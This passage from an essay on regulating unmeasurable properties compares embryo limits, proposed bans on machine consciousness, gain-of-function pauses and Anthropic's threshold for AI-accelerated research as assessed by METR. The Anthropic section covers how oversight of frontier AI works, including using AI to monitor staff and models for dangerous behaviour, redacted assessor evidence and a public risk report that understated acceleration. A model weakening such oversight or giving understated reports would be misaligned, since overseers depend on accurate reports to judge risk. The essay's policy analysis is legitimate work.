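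The facts about twinning and the streak have not changed since 1984. Scientists now give up more by obeying the limit, because they can see what they would learn by going further. That is a fair reason to reconsider a compromise, but it also gives opponents grounds to suspect that any limit will move as soon as it gets in the way. The HFEA's chief executive anticipated part of this complaint in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, where he accepted that scientific possibility alone is not a sufficient reason to change the law. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) attributes the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has earned, and urges care with any change. A 28-day limit would be as clear as the 14-day limit but harder to present as stable.

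The two sides also disagree about what the public wants. PET reports that the HFEA found evidence of public support for an extension if regulation is robust. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against the change, accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its consultation. Both could be right, because anyone can answer a consultation and people with strong views are the most likely to.

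The government had not formally answered the HFEA's earlier proposals for reform when PoliticsHome discussed them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, began reviewing the rule in early 2025. In February 2026, its *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced a meeting of more than 100 members of the public to deliberate on the rule. The rule still stood in early December 2026, and the Council's *Public dialogue* was still presenting three possible approaches to its future.

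### Embryos without a birthday

Changing the day limit would not help with stem-cell-based embryo models. Researchers make these from pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body and which organise themselves into structures resembling embryos. There is no fertilisation from which to count days, and the models can skip early stages. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew some for about eight days and found that they resembled 14-day embryos, so counting days in culture would have understated their development by about six days.

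It may be unclear whether the law on embryos applies to stem cell-based embryo models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that without reform, disproportionate legal action could effectively halt the field. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* describes the council's proposal, which would separate the models from embryos in law, ban transferring them into the womb of a woman or an animal, and ban developing models that can feel pain or be aware, if that ever becomes possible.

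An inspector can check whether someone has transferred an embryo model to a womb, but a ban on models capable of awareness names the property that the 14-day limit let everyone avoid defining. Without a shared timetable, the Council had to return to the question of how to define it. In 2025 the stem-cell society also prohibited growing models to the point where they might survive as a baby could, but that point is far beyond any stage people already disagree about. The search for better criteria continues. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces an ethical framework proposed by the biologist Naomi Moris and her colleagues.

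### Metzinger's argument

Machines have no normal course of development at all. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that could produce "synthetic phenomenology", his term for conscious experience in systems that biological evolution did not produce. His main argument has three premises:

1. Nobody should risk a second explosion of conscious suffering on Earth, at least until people understand consciousness and suffering much better. (Evolution caused the first, when it produced animals that could suffer.)
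2. There is no good theory of consciousness, and no good theory of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, so nobody can calculate the risk.
3. It is unethical to run incalculable risks of this magnitude.

The first premise depends partly on how many conscious machines there could be. People can copy software easily, so conscious machines might one day far outnumber human beings, and a few million researchers, officials and lawmakers would be responsible for how those machines feel. The premise also depends on Metzinger's assumption that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who gives the two equal weight could reply that conscious machines might have excellent lives, and that a ban would prevent those too.

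The second premise is the least controversial. The third is weaker than it looks, because a risk that nobody can calculate may be large or tiny. Metzinger needs some reason to think that artificial suffering is more than conceivable. He offers one in a footnote on commerce, where he says that companies would have an incentive to create suffering if it made a system learn faster across many tasks, but nobody knows whether it would.

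He does not claim that every conscious machine would suffer. A system can suffer, he argues, only if it meets four conditions:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states are negative, in the sense that it wants them to end.
- It cannot recognise its self-model as a model, and so cannot distance itself from those states. Metzinger calls this transparency, comparing it to looking through a window without seeing the glass.

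Each of the four conditions is necessary for suffering, but he doesn't claim that together they are sufficient. Engineers who reliably blocked any one of them would prevent suffering, even in a conscious machine. He hopes to use this to refine the moratorium. For instance, if researchers learned to build conscious systems that never identified with a negative state, the ban could allow such systems. He wants funding for this research and expects it to lead to repeal before 2050, to a ban that continues after 2050, or to a more detailed view of which kinds of experience, if any, people should create.

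A serious difficulty with the refinement, which Metzinger calls "diabolic", is that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it. Rowe and Martin could risk infecting their mice because an infected mouse in a sealed laboratory was an acceptable harm. But if an experiment showed that a machine can suffer, the machine would already have suffered. A better understanding of suffering could also help malicious people to cause it.

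### What "knowingly risks" would cover

The ban applies to research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. The part about aims has the usual weakness of a rule based on intent. Funders or journals could use it to turn away researchers who openly want to build conscious machines, but it doesn't cover a company that only wants a better programming assistant.

The ban's scope therefore depends on the part about risk, which has at least two readings. On one reading, a developer breaks the rule only if it knows that a project has a substantial chance of producing consciousness. No accepted theory gives that chance, so hardly anyone could know it, and the ban would cover little. On another, it is enough to know that nobody can rule consciousness out. Metzinger's second premise is that nobody can calculate the risk, so any developer who has read him may already know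 enough for the ban to apply. The ban could then stop most work on advanced AI, including work on systems that no consciousness researcher worries about.

A probability threshold would be a middle course. Metzinger later cited the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who estimate that the chance of some AI systems being conscious by 2030 is much higher than 0.1% and argue that people should take even smaller risks into account. A court could use such a figure, but it would first have to decide whose estimate counts.

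The word "knowingly" also gives companies a reason to avoid finding out. If a company employs people to study whether its models are conscious, a prosecutor could quote their memos, and the company can prevent this by forbidding the subject. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to carry out the same assessment, if they could agree on one.

### Krzanowski's objection and Metzinger's later view

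In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) argues that the case for the moratorium commits a category error, which means assigning a property to something of the wrong kind, as in "the number two is blue". In his view, Metzinger takes what people know about living creatures, applies it to imaginary machines, and draws conclusions about real ones. He thinks such speculation is harmless in philosophy but cannot justify stopping research worldwide.

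Part of this objection misreads Metzinger. Krzanowski writes that for Metzinger "any conscious system suffers", in the same way as human beings do. Yet Krzanowski also lists Metzinger's four conditions for suffering, three of which a conscious system might fail to meet. Metzinger also suggests that machine suffering could be so alien that people would not recognise it. A precautionary argument does not have to assert that machines *will* suffer. Showing that they could not, on the grounds that "conscious machine" makes no more sense than "blue number", would require a theory of consciousness, which Krzanowski does not supply.

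His complaint about evidence is stronger. He sees "some truth" in treating artificial suffering as a real possibility while people remain ignorant, but he points out that ignorance is common in AI research and thinks it should lead to careful study, not a ban. He also mentions, but does not develop, the objection that a ban would push the work underground or into military laboratories. This is especially worrying for consciousness research because public work, the most likely source of a better theory, would stop first.

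Metzinger (2025) did not repeat the call for a moratorium in *Applied ethics*. He still considers artificial suffering a serious risk and wants a more mature science of consciousness, but he thinks the most immediate danger may be that many people will come to believe machines are conscious when they very likely are not. He calls these beliefs "social hallucinations" and fears new religions or political movements built on them. As one remedy, he suggests prohibiting language models from using the word "I", so that they would call themselves "this model" or "this system".

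That rule would be almost as easy to check as a count of days, since anyone could read the output. It would not help a machine that suffered, and might make such a machine easier to ignore. Metzinger's two proposals guard against opposite errors, and without a test for consciousness it is hard to judge how much weight to give each.

### Why the tests depend on a theory

A regulator learns very little by asking a language model whether it is conscious. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could produce the same descriptions without feeling anything. Further training can also teach it to deny having feelings, whether or not it has them.

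In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a group of neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists proposed looking at how a system works instead. They derived 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. One of the theories, global workspace theory, holds that many specialised processes in the brain compete for a small shared space, and that information becomes conscious when this space broadcasts it to all of them. An assessor can check whether an AI system's design includes a workspace that has limited capacity and broadcasts to the other parts. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. The group concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators.

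They state that their method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that no evidence supports this assumption. Experiments on people may show that information in the global workspace is conscious, but every such experiment involves a living brain. The results fit equally well whether a workspace is enough by itself or produces consciousness only in combination with something about living tissue. McClelland calls this limit the "epistemic wall".

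Philosophers have tried to settle by argument whether a machine could be conscious. In a thought experiment by David Chalmers, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. It seems odd to suppose that your experience would vanish along the way, so Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on the computation, as functionalism holds. Critics reply that if functionalism is false, your experience would vanish, and you would go on reporting it because the chips would produce the same words. McClelland thinks the thought experiment settles nothing. He is just as critical of people who say that only living things can be conscious, since nobody has explained why biological processes should give rise to experience either.

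Combining many theories does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide how much weight each theory gets. In early 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model, which draws on a range of rival theories and perspectives instead of choosing one. The group found that the evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, though not decisively, and that the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems was much stronger.

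An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the law forbids any system with more than a 10% chance of being conscious. A model has most of the indicators, and two regulators agree that it has an 80% chance of being conscious if functionalism is true and none if it is false. They differ only in how likely they think functionalism is:

| | Confidence in functionalism | Chance that the model is conscious | Ruling |
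|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 60% | 48% | Forbidden |
| Regulator B | 10% | 8% | Allowed |

Further tests of the model would not make the regulators agree. Even if the tests showed that it had every indicator, and both regulators raised the 80% to 100%, Regulator B would arrive at exactly 10% and still allow it. Longer tasks and more human volunteers could reduce a disagreement about METR's time horizons, but these regulators disagree about how to interpret the measurements.

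McClelland would object to the calculation, because he thinks the evidence justifies no level of confidence either way about a machine with all the indicators. He does think the evidence can support a judgment about chimpanzees, because they share so much biology with people. He also thinks it reasonable to deny that the language models of 2024 were conscious, since their training explains why they talked about feelings. Others, such as the neuroscientist Megan Peters, think confidence declines gradually as creatures become less like us, rather than stopping at some point. On her view, a regulator could have a low but meaningful estimate of the chance that a machine is conscious. The law would still need a way to choose between her estimate and everyone else's.

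### Looking for a machine's fourteenth day

The 14-day limit on embryo research worked without a measure of moral standing because embryos pass through the same stages in nearly the same order, so biologists could stop well before the stages that worried most people. A good proxy for machine consciousness would need a similar sequence of stages, and some reason to think consciousness comes late in it.

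Training compute is easy to measure, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on it. Metzinger warns that a machine of fairly low intelligence might suffer intensely. If so, a compute limit could allow machines that suffer intensely while stopping large models that feel nothing.

Metzinger proposes a red line at the deliberate creation of even a rudimentary conscious self-model. An inspector could not apply this rule, because she would have to know whether the self-model was conscious. If the word "conscious" were removed, she might be able to check for a self-model, but the rule would then cover a warehouse robot that tracks the position of its own arm. Developers also don't design every part of a modern AI system. Training might produce a self-model that no one designed, and finding it would require tools for examining the inside of a network, whose reliability is open to dispute.

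The best prospect may be brain emulation, in which researchers copy an animal's nervous system in software. They have already emulated the wiring of a nematode worm and, more recently, of a fruit-fly larva. A regulator could use biology to rank animals by the evidence that they feel, then allow emulations of worms and fly larvae but not of animals for which the evidence is stronger. Anyone could check which species a project had copied. The philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the evidence about feeling in nematodes and insect larvae too thin to make a credible case either way, so a cautious regulator might set an even stricter limit. The rule would still rest on a guess about whether software can feel at all, but like the 14-day limit on embryo research, it would let people who disagree on that question accept the same limit.

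It would not help with language models, which don't copy any animal's brain. Developers can list their models in order of release, but they have no earlier cases in which consciousness appeared at a known point. A proxy for these systems can only be a precaution chosen by people who admit they don't know what they are preventing.

### What an agnostic would forbid

McClelland sees no good reason to expect that science will soon be able to tell whether a machine is conscious, though he does not say it never will. If he is right, the question may be as open in 2050 as it was in 2021. But he thinks lawmakers can act without answering it, because most moral concern is about sentience, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. A machine that consciously saw colours but had no good or bad experiences would not suffer.

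He therefore suggests asking whether any of a machine's states would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Researchers might establish that a self-driving car's experiences, if it had any, would include the road but not thoughts about the destination. They could try to establish in the same way whether those experiences would include pleasure or distress. Developers may build a machine that might be conscious if none of its states would feel good or bad, but they should not build it if any would.

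McClelland's proposal is narrower than Metzinger's ban, which covers all artificial consciousness until people know more. It is also narrower than a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza to avoid building any AI whose consciousness is in doubt. Developers can act on McClelland's proposal before there is a theory of consciousness, by trying to design systems without negative states. McClelland admits that working out the conditional answers would require further research.

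McClelland's rule runs into difficulty with reinforcement learning, which uses a grader's scores as rewards. Metzinger mentions several ways to describe negative feeling in computational terms, including as a prediction of negative reward. If such a prediction counts as negative feeling, the rule could forbid many systems trained this way. If it does not, someone has to explain what else a bad feeling in a machine would consist of, and the available evidence again comes from animals. The rule is practical only if useful AI can do without such states, and McClelland says it would be a problem if progress turned out to require them.

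## Ruling on doubtful cases: the gain-of-function pauses and AI thresholds

To apply McClelland's rule, someone would have to predict which states a machine will have before anyone builds it. Virologists have had to make similar predictions since 2012. In gain-of-function research, they alter a virus or other microbe so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. They hope to prepare vaccines and learn which natural mutations would be dangerous. Rules on this work forbid a property of the altered virus, but officials have to approve or reject an experiment before that virus exists.

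### The bird-flu pause of 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people. That December the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, without details that would help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

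A month later, 39 influenza researchers signed a letter announcing a voluntary pause (Richards, *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*). Paul Keim, who chaired the US government's advisory board on biosecurity, had promoted the idea together with Fouchier and Kawaoka (CIDRAP, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). The pause was to last 60 days. It covered research on highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals" (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). The signatories also agreed to stop experiments with the live strains that already spread between ferrets. This second promise was easy to apply because everyone knew which strains it covered and who had them. The first was harder, since researchers had to predict whether their experiments would make the virus more transmissible.

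The researchers extended the pause so that governments could review safety and security, and it lasted about a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume the research. By then, reviewers had reached different conclusions. A Dutch advisory commission accepted the existing laboratory in Rotterdam, which was one step below the highest safety level, while Fouchier and colleagues report that Canada's public health agency required the highest level for viruses of this kind. Nobody knew how well the ferret strains would spread among people, so both decisions were defensible. In January 2013, the researchers ended the pause in countries that had settled their rules. Those in the United States, or with American funding,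 waited a few weeks longer for a new federal policy.

### "Reasonably anticipated"

The US government imposed the next pause in 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories made it reconsider which experiments to fund, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. On 17 October it stopped new funding for some work on influenza and on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the pause to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials expected to do so in 2015, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014), but the policy was not adopted until December 2017.

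Under this wording, a scientist's purpose did not matter. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* instead described the rule as covering projects whose "intent" was to make a virus more dangerous. The difference affected MERS research. The MERS virus doesn't readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers adapted it until it made mice ill and then used the mice to test vaccines and drugs. A researcher could truthfully have said that she intended to test a vaccine. But she also expected to produce a virus more harmful to a mammal, so the official wording covered her work.

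It was also unclear how large or how likely a change had to be to fall under the pause. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American in 2014 that viruses are always mutating, which makes it hard to say how much deliberate mutation might be "reasonably anticipated" to increase the danger. The government left researchers and funding officers to discuss and decide this for each grant.

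Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later let ten of them go ahead, five on influenza and five on MERS. To grant an exception, the head of the funding agency had to find the work urgently necessary for public health or national security. The exceptions suggest that the pause's wording covered a good deal of work that the government wanted, though they don't prove that the ten projects were harmless.

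The pause covered only three kinds of virus and only federally funded work, so a laboratory with private funds could carry on. Some federally funded projects also continued after the kind of discussion Casadevall had worried about. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause applied to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that was working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology to combine parts of bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not apply because nobody had shown that the parent virus caused disease in people. It offered to stop and alert the NIH if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the parent. The NIH agreed.

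One hybrid later made specially bred mice sicker than the parent virus did. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately, and EcoHealth replied that it had reported it in a 2018 progress report. The NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The tenfold limit handled a doubtful case sensibly, because a measurement during the experiment could correct a bad prediction. But it relied on the laboratory to report its own results and on the NIH to read the reports.

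### Four rules in nine years

In December 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were microbes that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent, and that were likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. Disease surveillance and vaccine development were exempt. The funding agency decided whether to refer a project to a group of HHS reviewers, then decided whether to fund it after receiving their advice. Unlike the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee of the 1970s, the reviewers met in private, and HHS did not publish their names.

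They reviewed three projects in about five years. The first two, which they approved, were influenza studies at Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. Either scientists were proposing very little of this work or agencies were not referring it. Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021) supports the second explanation by quoting an NIH official from a *Vanity Fair* article: "If you ban gain-of-function research, you ban all of virology." The official added that researchers had been doing it anyway since the moratorium. The official was anonymous and can't speak for the whole agency. But in January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS had never set a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so agencies had no consistent way to decide what to refer.

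A White House policy of May 2024 finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome met the definition if experts in the field would generally expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not have to be confident, but highly unlikely outcomes did not count. This was a real improvement on 2014, although reviewers could still disagree about whether, say, a 3% likelihood was trivial.

The definition was never properly tested, because on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The replacement came in July 2026, about ten months late. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the new policy ends federal support for such research, sets up a government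 board to review doubtful proposals, and was due to take effect in mid-November. Officials will also look into rules for privately funded work.

According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the new policy appears to cover every pathogen instead of a fixed list. It bars funding for seven categories of research, including making a pathogen better at spreading or evading the immune system, reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus, and creating mirror-image life. Researchers must assess the risks and benefits themselves before they apply for funding. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

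Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance. In the meantime, 40 projects they had suspended in 2025 remained on hold. About half were on tuberculosis, an odd target for a policy against pandemics because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, told reporters that the policy could prove either too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, although CIDRAP notes that, by its own terms, the policy does not ban essential medical products. That exemption helps only researchers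 who are sure they qualify. Someone who faces a five-year ban for one wrong guess will probably avoid any borderline experiment, and official counts of the projects the government stopped will not include the experiments that researchers avoided.

### The burden of proof

A rule for doubtful cases must assign the burden of proof. Either the work waits until the researcher shows that it is safe enough, or it continues until the regulator shows that it is too dangerous. In 2014 Casadevall objected that there was no real evidence that the paused experiments were so risky. This objection is strong only if the regulator bears the burden. If the researcher bears it, a lack of evidence would keep the work stopped, since there may be no evidence of safety either for an experiment that nobody has done.

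There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the researchers who want to do the work. They know the most about it, can run preliminary tests and stand to gain. If regulators had to prove danger, researchers would also have a reason not to investigate possible dangers. But it can be impossible to prove that something will not happen, and patients who would have benefited from a vaccine have no part in the proceedings. How heavy the burden should be therefore depends on how much harm would come from wrongly allowing the work and from wrongly blocking it.

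Let *p* be the probability that the work would produce the prohibited property. Let *S* be the cost of a wrongful stop, in which the work would have been harmless, and *G* the cost of a wrongful go-ahead, in which it produces the property. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. Then on average:

cost of stopping = (1 − p) × S

cost of going ahead = p × G

Stopping is the better choice when p × G is larger than (1 − p) × S, which is the same as:

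**stop if p > S / (S + G)**

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the work should stop when the property is more likely than not. If a wrongful go-ahead is 99 times as bad as a wrongful stop, a probability just over 1% is enough to stop the work. By the same formula, a juror who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

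Suppose a laboratory wants to adapt a coronavirus to mice to test a vaccine, and reviewers worry that the adapted virus would also spread more easily among people. Using invented numbers, suppose that wrongly stopping the project would delay the vaccine, at a cost of $5 million. If a virus with the property had a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping and causing a pandemic, and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, wrongly approving the project would cost $100 million on average. The threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8%. A reviewer who puts *p* at 2% should approve the project, and one who puts it at 10% should stop it.

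Changing the chance of escape changes the result:

| Chance of a pandemic if the virus has the property | Average cost of a wrongful go-ahead | Stop if *p* is above | Reviewer who says 2% | Reviewer who says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 0.5% | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | 4.8% | Approve | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | 33% | Approve | Approve |

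In the top and bottom rows, the reviewers' disagreement about *p* doesn't affect the ruling. The formula is mainly useful in practice because it can show when a heated dispute doesn't matter, or which number is worth spending money to estimate more precisely.

Ruling by estimated risk fails when the estimates are too far apart, as they have been for influenza. In 2014 Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with a virulent, transmissible strain had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would cause less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of the first estimate is about three million times as high as his. When estimates differ this much, anyone can get the ruling they want by choosing which one to use, so someone has to decide in advance whose estimate counts.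 Using the highest credible estimate is cautious, but it gives the most worried expert on the panel a veto.

The formula also fails if people treat a disaster such as human extinction as infinitely bad, because the threshold then falls to zero and any project with the slightest chance of contributing to such a disaster has to stop. Another problem is that it offers only two choices, when a good reviewer would often look for a third, such as using a weakened parent strain or setting a limit like EcoHealth's, at which the laboratory must stop and report.

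### Anthropic's threshold

A similar ruling came up in AI in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models improve, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier pace. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration.

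The second route applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. "Expect" serves much the same purpose here as "reasonably anticipated" did for viruses. Including it is justified because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late.

The filings Anthropic made while preparing to sell shares to the public show how its view changed. On 26 October it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment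 uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. The 10 November filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

### What METR found

METR had published its own assessment five days earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

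METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, grew before and after October 2025. Growth was 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier progress had been understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

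METR also had to judge what caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

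Nobody could have reached this result from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public record is consistent with steady progress apart from a single jump, and that adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some specialists had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

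Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and explained why a doubling is larger than it sounds. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more compute. Suppose methods normally contribute two thirds of it and compute one third. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If the two contribute equally, methods must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and Cotra assumed that compute and labour matter equally:

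progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

To improve methods three times as fast with the same experimental compute, a company would therefore need nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for a speed-up of two to three times, which would require four to nine times the labour, then raised the estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, which is close to Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May and found that a staff survey on the use of its models provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

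The decision rule shows roughly how Anthropic should have ruled. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that progress had at least doubled was about 40%. Anthropic should then have declared the threshold met unless a mistaken declaration would do more than two thirds as much harm as a missed one. Someone who trusted the figure of 1.4 would get a much lower probability and could reasonably have waited.

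### The redactions and the August report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers, which is a legitimate worry in a report about how to do AI research faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could share its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but some of the gaps were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. The missing material included forecasts for future models, which an outsider would need most to check a ruling based on expectation.

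The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

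The public sentence was accurate if 1.97 was the right number. But the uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than the 0.03 gap between 1.97 and two, so they gave no real basis for telling the public that the factor was below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it.

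### Who should decide

Anthropic ruled on its own case. A company can do this quickly and with all the evidence, but it would also bear most of the losses from a stop. Anthropic says it had missed an acceleration before, and METR concluded in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still deserves some credit for the November ruling, because it made the ruling before current models made it necessary, and in a document where misleading investors is illegal. But a company selling shares might also want to tell investors that its research is speeding up, so the ruling was not clearly against its interests.

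The ruling also placed little burden on Anthropic. According to Zinner, the measures the policy plans for this stage include recording critical development work, using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and more ambitious security research. None of these requires a halt. If crossing the threshold had meant stopping all training, *S* in the decision rule would have been far larger, and Anthropic would have had a strong reason to insist on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

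METR had less at stake and revealed the gap between the public and private reports. But it depended on Anthropic for access, had no power to stop anything, and could not show readers the most important evidence. A company that disliked an assessor's findings could decline to invite it back.

A regulator could demand the documents, keep them confidential and order a stop. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need a larger role. The history of gain-of-function research is a reason not to expect too much from this. The NIH was paying for the experiments it had to judge, and federal reviewers saw three projects in five years. Then a new administration suspended 40, many of them on a disease that was an unlikely source of a pandemic.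 The government first reviewed too few projects and then suspended them too indiscriminately, and researchers had trouble predicting its decisions in both periods.

A regulator for AI could avoid some of this by deciding in advance how to rule on doubtful cases. It could require a company to report a range instead of a single figure, have an assessor with guaranteed access check the calculation, and treat a threshold as met whenever the range includes it. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so under this rule Anthropic would have had to show that it was still below the threshold. A company would have a good reason to collect better data, since a narrower range would mean fewer false alarms. It would also be tempted to choose the analysis that gave the lowest range, so the assessor would have to choose the method before seeing the results.

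## Verifying when the instruments are disputed: nuclear test bans

METR could study Anthropic's internal data because Anthropic gave it access. The governments that negotiated nuclear test bans from 1958 had to assess explosions inside a rival's territory, mostly from vibrations recorded thousands of kilometres away. For three decades they agreed fairly well on what a nuclear test was but argued about whether their instruments could detect one.

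### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of the Earth's crust slide past each other. Both produce several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior by compressing the rock, much as sound compresses air. Surface waves are slower and travel along the Earth's surface.

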